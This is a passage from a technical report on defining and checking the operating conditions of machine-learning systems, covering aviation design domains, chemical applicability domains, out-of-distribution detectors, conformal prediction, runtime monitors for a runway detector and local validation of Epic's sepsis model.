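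A numeric limit also needs a measuring procedure. Enlarging a photograph can increase the distance between the eyes from 20 pixels to 64 without adding detail, so the limit should apply to the original file. A blurred photograph can also have 64 pixels between the eyes, so blur needs its own limit.

Some useful limits are categories, such as a type of text. Workado's model was about 98 per cent accurate on research abstracts, and its customers could easily have told whether a text was one. Other limits depend on quantities that users can only estimate, such as the number of people who contributed to a DNA mixture. For these, the envelope should state how far off the estimate may be, so that users can check every plausible value.

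### Operational design domains

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle may contain limits of this kind on weather, place, time of day and traffic. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the developer's safety guarantees still hold outside that domain.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea for aircraft by asking developers for two descriptions. The first covers the whole system and its surroundings, and the second covers the data that reach the machine-learning component. For a landing aid that finds the runway with a camera, EASA puts altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather in the first description, and adds the brightness and contrast of the image in the second. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for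 AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the names are confusing. Carmakers call the description of the whole system the "operational design domain", while EASA calls it the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" for the description of the component.

The second description makes more of the limits checkable. A neural network that finds runways receives pixels but no weather report. Fog affects the network partly by lowering image contrast, which software can measure in every image. A limit on contrast would also catch a dirty lens, which would not appear in a weather report.

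Engineers usually define a road vehicle's operational design domain by driving scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining it by parameters of the data. This suits an input check because software can read a parameter directly, but has to recognise a scenario before comparing it with a list.

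Pai, writing about the camera system that detects No Entry signs, adds that the domain should describe how often each input occurs as well as which inputs are allowed, because the error rate depends on the mix. Some of the sign detector's limits, such as a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, are easy to check. But a deployer can't check a frequency on a single input, and has to log many inputs and compare their mix with the one in the envelope.

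EASA tells developers to define these parameters but says little about how. Werner and colleagues therefore propose a table that gives the range and distribution of each one. They tried it on software that helps aircraft avoid collisions and got a more detailed domain than others had written for the same task. The added detail helps only if it includes the conditions that cause errors. EASA's paper is guidance, not law, but the agency has begun to write formal rules, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

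### Conditions that resist a full description

A serious objection to writing down the operating envelope is that developers often choose machine learning because nobody can fully specify the conditions, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out. If engineers could list everything that makes a runway recognisable in an image, they could write ordinary software to find the runway. They can't, so any list of limits for such images will probably leave something out.

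An experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how much a partial list can miss. They trained a small neural network to draw a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. Their domain required a single nearby runway with the usual painted markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft's position and tilt also had to fall within six numerical ranges. Their images came from a public synthetic set labelled with position and tilt but not weather, so they could check only the six ranges. Only 64 per cent of the training images met them, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

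The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 test images. The scoring was strict: even a box in the right place counted as an error if it fitted the runway loosely. The check on position and tilt rejected about a fifth of the images. The published figures imply that the network was wrong on about 22 per cent of the rejected images and 20 per cent of the accepted ones, so passing the check was almost no help in predicting whether the network would be right.

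Adding heavy blur to the same images raised the error rate to 61.6 per cent, and adding heavy simulated fog raised it to 29.3 per cent. The check on position and tilt could not detect either change, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

So the factors that mattered most were not the easiest to measure. Developers should first find out which factors cause errors and then look for a way to measure them, even if that means adding a sensor or computing a blur score from the image. This approach will miss any factor nobody thought of, which is one reason researchers have also built similarity scores that software learns from data.

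### Applicability domains in chemistry

Companies can sometimes submit a computer prediction of a chemical's toxicity instead of a laboratory test, and regulators already ask for a check on each prediction. The software relies on chemicals with similar structures behaving similarly, which gives no support to a prediction for a chemical unlike those the model learned from.

In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating these models. The third requires "a defined domain of applicability", the range of chemical structures and effects for which the model is reliable to a stated degree. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) illustrates this with a model of how strongly alcohols act as narcotics. The developer fits a line relating effect to molecular weight, using the known effects of ethanol,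 propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

The line might still be right for octanol, but similar patterns have failed for other chemicals. Among aldehydes, the relationship between toxicity and how readily the chemical dissolves in fat doesn't hold for molecules with more than ten carbon atoms, which do harm in a different way.

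Regulators later found that approving a model was not enough, because a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore tells assessors to ask four questions about each prediction:

- Was the input correct?
- Is the substance inside the domain?
- Is the prediction reliable?
- Does it suit the regulatory purpose?

If the substance is clearly outside the envelope, assessors should normally disregard the prediction. They may make an exception when, for example, a laboratory test is impossible and a number is still needed. Near the boundary, they should expect more uncertainty and check reliability more closely. According to ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, the framework records ten years of experience in evaluating such predictions under EU law.

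The framework separates the model from the prediction, much as forensic scientists separate foundational validity from validity as applied. It is a strong precedent for AI because it already covers neural networks and assessors apply it to single predictions. It needs one adjustment, because chemists draw the domain around the training data, whereas an operating envelope has to be based on the cases used to measure accuracy.

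### Leverage

Chemists often use a number called leverage to decide whether a chemical is too far from the others. For a model that fits a straight line to one property, the leverage of a new case with value *x* is

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}$$

where *n* is the number of cases used to fit the line, x̄ is their mean, and *S*ₓₓ is the sum of their squared distances from the mean. The further *x* is from the mean, the higher its leverage and the less certain the position of the line at that point.

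The usual warning limit for leverage is 3*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of fitted parameters (two for a straight line, its slope and intercept) and *n* is the number of cases used to fit the line. The limit is three times the average leverage of those cases, which is always *p*/*n*.

Suppose *n* is 30, the mean is 10 and *S*ₓₓ is 120. The limit is 3 × 2/30, or 0.2.

| New value | Calculation | Leverage | Result |
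|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/30 + 16/120 | 0.17 | Inside |
| 16 | 1/30 + 36/120 | 0.33 | Outside |

The boundaries are about 5.5 and 14.5. A deployer could write those two numbers into the envelope so users would not have to calculate anything.

The OECD gives a real example of a model that predicts how poisonous chemicals are to the fathead minnow, a small fish. The developers fitted it to 86 chemicals using one property, so the limit was 3 × 2/86, or 0.07. Two of the eight new chemicals in the test exceeded that limit, as did six of the 86 used to fit the model.

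The limit is a convention. Way2Drug, a website that makes predictions about chemicals, instead flags a new chemical by default if its leverage is above the 99th percentile of the values in the training set.

Leverage also doesn't detect gaps in the data. The 30 values in the worked example would have the same mean and the same *S*ₓₓ if 15 of them were 8 and the other 15 were 12. A new value of 10 would then have the lowest possible leverage, although the data contain nothing between 8 and 12. A value of 14 would also pass, although it is higher than anything in the data. Other methods can find such gaps by estimating how densely the data fill each region, but fewer chemicals pass their checks.

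A chemical can also have low leverage even though it contains a toxic group of atoms that none of the training chemicals had. The OECD therefore treats leverage as one aid to an expert's decision. Leverage is best used the same way for AI systems, on a few measured factors such as brightness or resolution. A high value is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low value does not show that the output is right.

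### Why a list of ranges is not enough

Suppose five factors affect the accuracy of a face search: resolution, blur, brightness, contrast and the angle of the face. If testers divide each factor into four levels, from best to worst, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testers who vary one factor at a time and keep the others at their best need only 16 conditions, one with every factor at its best and three more for each factor. An envelope that lists the five ranges would then appear to cover all 1,024 combinations, although the testers never tried more than one factor below its best level at a time.

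Two factors that are harmless separately can be harmful together. OECD describes an example among chemicals that harm fish and other water life. Simple chains of carbon atoms act as narcotics, and they still do when a halogen atom, such as chlorine, is added. Simple esters, another kind of chemical, also act as narcotics. But an ester with a halogen atom in one particular position is drastically more toxic, because it reacts with large molecules in the body. Testing halogens and esters separately would not have revealed this.

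Software testers often handle combinations of factors with pairwise coverage, choosing test conditions so that every level of one factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. Five factors with four levels each form 10 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160. Each condition covers 10 of these, so at least 16 conditions are needed, and a set of exactly 16 that covers them all exists. Varying one factor at a time also takes 16 conditions but covers only 70 of the 160 combinations.

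To measure accuracy, testers need many inputs in each condition. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in that condition is below 1 per cent. At 300 inputs per combination, pairwise coverage would take 4,800 inputs, compared with 307,200 for all 1,024 combinations.

The 16 conditions include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three factors. This gap matters for police searches because surveillance stills often have several faults at once.

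Testers can partly fill gaps in test coverage by also testing the hardest corner, the condition with every factor at the worst level the envelope allows. If the system does well there, and if worsening any factor can only make the task harder, it should do at least as well everywhere else in the envelope. If it does badly, the testers can tighten the limits and test the new corner.

The assumption about difficulty does not always hold. The results of Cuellar and colleagues suggest that a blurred face may be the hardest case for finding the right person but a fairly easy one for rejecting strangers. Testers therefore need a separate corner of the envelope for each kind of error, and they have to find each one by experiment.

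When testing every combination of conditions is impractical, a reasonable minimum is to test every pair of values from different factors, plus the combination of extreme values most likely to cause each kind of error. The envelope should then list the combinations tested as well as the ranges. EASA also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. For example, the envelope for a face search might require at least 64 pixels between the eyes when the face is turned to the camera and 100 when it is turned away, provided tests supported both limits.

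### A specimen envelope

The envelope below is for the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested. The task is to draw a box around one runway in a single image.

| Factor | Tested range | How to measure it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite positioning | Wrong on 20% of about 1,760 images that met all the limits on position and tilt |
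| Vertical angle of approach | −3.8° to −2.2° | Satellite positioning | Same test |
| Sideways angle of approach | −4° to 4° | Satellite positioning | Same test |
| Roll and yaw | −10° to 10° each | Motion sensors | Same test |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Motion sensors | Same test |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight | No measure yet | Simulated fog raised errors to 24–29% |
| Blur | None added | Blur score, still to be chosen | Defocus raised errors to 25–62% |
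| Confidence threshold | 0.695 | Configuration file | Setting used in the tests |
| Source of images | Synthetic | Record of the installation | No test on real footage |

The figures for fog and blur come from all 2,212 test images, including those outside the limits on position and tilt. An input is inside the envelope only if it meets the condition in every row. If nobody can measure a condition, the user should record it as unknown, not as a pass.

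The evidence column shows that this detector is not ready for use. An error rate of 20 per cent is too high for a landing aid, even with strict scoring, and the researchers did not test the detector on the real images that an aircraft would supply. A list of ranges alone would not have revealed either problem. The 20 per cent is also an average over all the distances and angles, so a fuller version would give separate results for, say, images taken more than two miles out.

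AI developers more often describe a model's limits in a model card, a short document that they publish with it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, asked developers to report results for each relevant factor and for combinations of factors. A card that did so would supply much of the evidence column. Many cards instead give an intended use, a description of the training data, average scores on standard tests and a general paragraph about limitations. That paragraph might warn, for example, that accuracy may fall in poor light, without giving the light level at which this happens.

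Even a thorough model card describes only the model. The OECD has one reporting form that the developer fills in about the model and another that the user fills in about the prediction. A model card resembles the developer's form, but deployers of AI systems would also need something like the user's form, with the measured values for each input beside the limits. For the runway detector, this could be an automatic log with one line per image, giving the distance, the angles, the blur score and the threshold.

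## Can software recognise inputs unlike those it was tested on?

Software can usually recognise an input completely unlike its reference examples, such as a handwritten digit sent to a program that classifies photographs. But it misses most inputs that differ only a little, such as a photograph of an animal that resembles the ones in its reference examples. Written limits cover only the factors somebody thought to list, so researchers in out-of-distribution detection try to give each input a single score for how familiar it is overall.

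A developer first chooses a score and computes it for a set of reference inputs. The developer then sets a threshold that most of them exceed, commonly 95 per cent. With 1,000 reference inputs, that is roughly the 50th lowest score. In use, the software computes the same score for each new input and flags any that fall below the threshold. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, state the rule as

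$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise flag it}$$

where *S* is the score and λ is the threshold.

Researchers usually take the reference inputs from the training data. To check an accuracy claim, a deployer should take them from the test data instead. In the earlier skin-lesion example, a detector that used the training data would not flag the phone photographs, which were missing from the test data.

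### Four scores

A neural network that classifies images turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and then into one number for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Two of the most common scores use the logits and two use the features. In all four, a higher score means a more familiar input.

**Maximum softmax probability.** The softmax formula converts the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

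$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The idea is that a network will hesitate between classes when it receives something strange.

**Energy.** This score adds up the exponentials of the logits without converting them into shares:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is the negative of the energy, so familiar inputs have low energy and high scores. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives one image logits of 10 and 6, and another image logits of 4 and 0. Both images get a top softmax probability of 98.2 per cent, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. Their energy scores are 10.02 and 4.02, so a test that flags scores below 7 would flag only the second image. Its low logits suggest that the network found little evidence of either animal.

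**Mahalanobis distance.** The developer computes the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$S(x) = -\min_c \,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

Here *f* stands for the features of the new input. The matrix gives a difference more weight when the feature normally varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first and 0.25 in the second. Chemists use leverage, a measure based on the same idea, to set the domain of a model.

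**Nearest-neighbour distance.** The software finds the reference input whose features are *k*-th closest to those of the new input, and the score is the negative of the distance between them:

$$S(x) = -\lVert f - f_{(k)} \rVert$$

Unlike leverage, this score can find gaps in the reference data. In the earlier example, where half the values are 8 and half are 12, a new value of 10 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour.

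### Easy and hard cases

One of the two measures researchers use to compare detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 50 per cent and a perfect one gets 100.

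The second is the false positive rate at 95 per cent acceptance, or FPR95. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. A "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, although most people would use the term for a false alarm.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports both measures for two widely used networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The "far" test images come from sets with little connection to those classes, such as close-ups of textures. The "near" ones show things that resemble the classes but don't belong to any of them. The table gives the FPR95, so lower is better.

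| Score | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51% | 66% | 52% | 82% |
| Energy | 38% | 69% | 85% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63% | 85% | 30% | 66% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 34% | 71% | 32% | 70% |

All four scores failed to flag about two-thirds or more of the near images. Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the four on ResNet-50 and the best on ViT-B/16, so a detector's results on one network don't reliably predict its results on another. Newer methods have improved mainly on the far images, which are easier to detect. SCALE, the best of them on ResNet-50, missed 17 per cent of far images but still missed 60 per cent of near ones.

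Detectors that use a network trained on both images and text show the same pattern. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), the familiar images were small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The detector accepted 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits as familiar, but 60 per cent of images from a similar collection showing ten other kinds. A vendor that tested only on digits could truthfully advertise almost perfect detection.

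Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best for every version. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and which detector was paired with which version accounted for another 21 per cent. Average detection was better in more accurate versions, up to the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. A vendor who retrains a model to make it more accurate may therefore weaken its detector, and should test both again.

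It is hard to choose a detector before anyone knows what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, predicted a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of how a trained network arranges its features. When they applied the method to a network design it had not seen, the average gap in performance between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. They worked with small images, so a deployer would still need to test the shortlist on its own kind of input.

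### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 images, of which 200 are unlike those its AI system was tested on. A detector that catches 80 per cent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 650 images, 490 of them wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
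| Off-distribution | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, about 25 per cent, and the software misses 40 off-distribution images. Half the flags would be correct if off-distribution images made up about 6 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent.

The detector is still useful. Staff can find 80 per cent of the off-distribution images by reviewing the 650 flagged ones, which are 6.5 per cent of the workload. Off-distribution images make up 0.4 per cent of the unflagged images, compared with 2 per cent of all the images. But three in four flags are false alarms, so staff may start to ignore the flags.

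This detector's FPR95 is 20 per cent, close to SCALE's on far images. If it were 71 per cent, like the nearest-neighbour score's on near images, the hospital would catch 58 of the 200 and miss 142. Of the 548 flags it would get, about 11 per cent would be right. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a deployer has to estimate that separately to predict how many flags it will get and how many will be right.

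### Detection is impossible in general

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough of these examples, gets as close as we like to the best detector available, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are.

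The first result applies when the inputs are unrestricted. The same image might then come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The best decision about that image depends on how often each source produces it, and familiar examples contain no information about the unfamiliar source.

The second result assumes that no input can come from both sources. Even then, detection can be unlearnable under technical conditions on the range of detectors the method may choose from. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either unfamiliar or a rare familiar one that the examples missed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is still not learnable without the conditions on the detectors, even when the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

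Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can be learned if every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that it can also be learned for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. This fits the benchmarks, where detectors do much better on images that are very different from the familiar ones than on images that are similar to them.

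The theorems rule out a general guarantee, so a vendor should not claim that its detector will catch every unusual input. The vendor can still measure how often the detector catches a particular hazard, such as children's X-rays sent to a tool for adults. A deployer can ask for that figure for each hazard it expects.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more practical objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A network that separates cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, and it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if some feature fits. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the label is, and scores based on features measure whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual.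 An input from a new source can have a confident label and an ordinary representation, so both kinds of score can miss it.

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network told its three classes apart with about 95 per cent accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing.

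Familiar inputs can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is less confident in any single label. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of unknown classes, scores based on logits had an AUROC of only about 60 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. In a test on text, a language model classified the relationship between two sentences with 96 per cent accuracy, but the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples also accepted more than 90 per cent of those from two other collections.

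Several obvious remedies helped only in part. Li and colleagues trained one network to have low confidence on outside images. It became better at detecting unfamiliar images on most benchmarks, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10 per cent. They gave another network, which classified keyboards and porcupines, an extra class for "anything else" and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks did better, but a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples still could not fully separate them using features from the largest network they tried.

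The critique is convincing for new classes that resemble old ones. It is weaker for changes in image quality, because software can measure blur or brightness directly from the pixels without relying on what the classifier learned. Li and colleagues reply that people usually want a system to classify a noisy image correctly, not to flag it. That is reasonable if the system's accuracy on such images has been tested. Otherwise, a flag lets the user know that no accuracy figure applies to the image, even if the answer turns out to be right.

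### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Systems sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues, whose review treats out-of-distribution detection as crucial to safety assurance for autonomous systems, describe a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn one sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs would accept that sign, because it is familiar, and the system would still misread it. They also mention software that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is ordinary on either scale, so checking the number alone would not reveal the mistake.

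Krumpl and colleagues measured how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROCs for three scores across the 56 networks. GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network with their usual values.

| Score | Familiar or unfamiliar input | Right or wrong answer on a familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91% | 85% |
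| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89% | 63% |
| GRAM | 90% | 50% |

Of the familiar inputs, the first column counts only those the network classified correctly. By that measure, the three scores were about equally good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but GRAM did no better than chance at spotting errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the network's probabilities were the best at detecting errors. Deployers who mainly want to catch wrong answers should therefore choose a different score from deployers who want to know whether the test results apply.

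The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows the same gap with a direct measure of image quality. Their check computed each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The percentages below follow from their published results.

| Images | Network's error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
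|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Mild random noise | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

In every row, the check flagged right and wrong answers at similar rates. It flagged nearly all the images with heavy fog, although the network still found the runway correctly in 71 per cent of them. The frosted-glass blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but the check flagged 19 per cent of the blurred images, the same share as for ordinary ones.

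A direct measure can therefore detect one kind of damage very well but fail to detect another that looks just as bad to a person. An added sharpness measure might detect the frosted-glass blur, but the developers would need to test it on that blur to find out.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Dario and colleagues list it among the available monitors but did not test it.

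The developer takes *n* calibration cases with known answers, which the model did not learn from. For each case, the developer computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. To be right 90 per cent of the time with 999 cases, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off *q*. For a new input, the software returns every answer whose score is at most *q*:

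$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

If *q* is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30 per cent. For a photograph to which the model assigns probabilities of 60 per cent for cat, 35 per cent for dog and 5 per cent for fox, the set is {cat, dog}. A set with several answers is a warning to the user that the model's prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the true answer is in } C(x)\big) \ge 0.90$$

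The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, which would produce larger sets. But it requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases. More exactly, every ordering of the cases, including the new one, must be equally likely. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so, like a headline accuracy figure, it can hide poor results in one condition.

Suppose the set contains the right answer for 95 per cent of clear images and 45 per cent of poor ones. If 90 per cent of calibration images are clear, the average is 90 per cent, as promised. If only 30 per cent of the images in use are clear, it drops to 60 per cent. In general, the guarantee can weaken by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

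$$\Pr\big(\text{the true answer is in } C(x)\big) \ge 0.90 - d_{TV}$$

Developers can repair some of this. If software can tell clear images from poor ones, they can calibrate each group separately and restore 90 per cent in both. If they know how much more common some kinds of case are in use than in calibration, they can give those cases more weight, provided the right answer for a given input has not changed. Neither method helps with a condition missing from the calibration cases, because there are no such cases to calibrate on or weight. If the cat-and-dog network rates an aeroplane as 97 per cent cat, conformal prediction returns the set {cat}, with no sign of doubt.

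The same method can set the threshold of an unfamiliarity score so that the detector flags at most 5 per cent of familiar inputs on average. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

### Combining monitors

Since each method misses something, Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in sequence on the runway images. The first checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the written limits, and the second was the check on image properties. The third compared numbers from the network's last layer with those recorded when the network had been right, so it was designed to predict errors rather than recognise unfamiliar images.

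Together, the monitors cut the wrong answers that got through from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of the ordinary test images. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this rate of false rejections is too high for safety-critical use.

The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because the monitors together rejected 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the errors that got through to about 12.0 per cent of all images, only 1.5 percentage points more than with the monitors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted. The third monitor alone rejected only 10.6 per cent of the images, and the error rate among those it accepted was nearly as low, at 18.1 per cent.

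Combining monitors makes more sense for damaged images, because the monitors have different weaknesses there. Under heavy random noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of the images. The third monitor caught only about 6 per cent of these errors, perhaps because the noise disrupted the internal numbers it relied on. The check on image properties caught them all because it rejected every image. But under the medium frosted-glass blur, the two monitors together caught only 29 per cent of the errors.

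Adding monitors does not guarantee a safer system. Each extra monitor rejects more images, so fewer errors get through even if it rejects images at random. Before relying on a monitor, a deployer should compare it with random rejection of the same share of inputs, and test it separately on each kind of damage or unfamiliar input it is supposed to catch.

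## How can a deployer tell whether an accuracy claim holds at its own site?

The most reliable way is local validation, in which the deployer independently establishes the correct answers for a sample of its own cases and then tests the system on them. Checking individual inputs can show that some look unusual, but it does not give an error rate for the cases a particular hospital or police force receives.

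The deployer draws a random sample from all the cases the system has processed, including those where it raised no alarm. People who have not seen the system's output then decide the correct answer for each case. The deployer counts the system's errors overall and in each condition that might matter, such as an age group, a ward or a type of camera.

The hard part is often getting correct answers that don't depend on the AI's output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the correct answer. This takes little extra work because the report already exists. But if the radiologist saw the AI's output first and followed it, the two will agree even when both are wrong, and the measured accuracy will be too high. A deployer can avoid this by initially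 storing the system's outputs without showing them to staff.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, a measure of how well the scores rank patients with sepsis above those without it.

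Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the university's own health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, their published figures give these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
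|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so it could have made a difference for at most 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong, despite the gap between its figures and 0.63. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. A hospital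 wants a warning before its doctors notice sepsis, and Epic's test had not measured whether the model gives one.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts but could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

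Results from one hospital also did not reliably predict results at the next. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results for the model's first version from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine sites that were hospitals in a single network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

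### Did the second version fix it?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at all four, and its AUROC roughly matched or exceeded Epic's figures.

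| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that knew only the AUROC could still make a serious mistake in setting its alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

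The last row of the table follows Epic's own advice not to rely on scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Whether a patient is excluded depends partly on how quickly the hospital's laboratory returns blood counts. At Michigan, 70 per cent of sepsis cases remained after the exclusion, and the model caught 60 per cent of those, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases.

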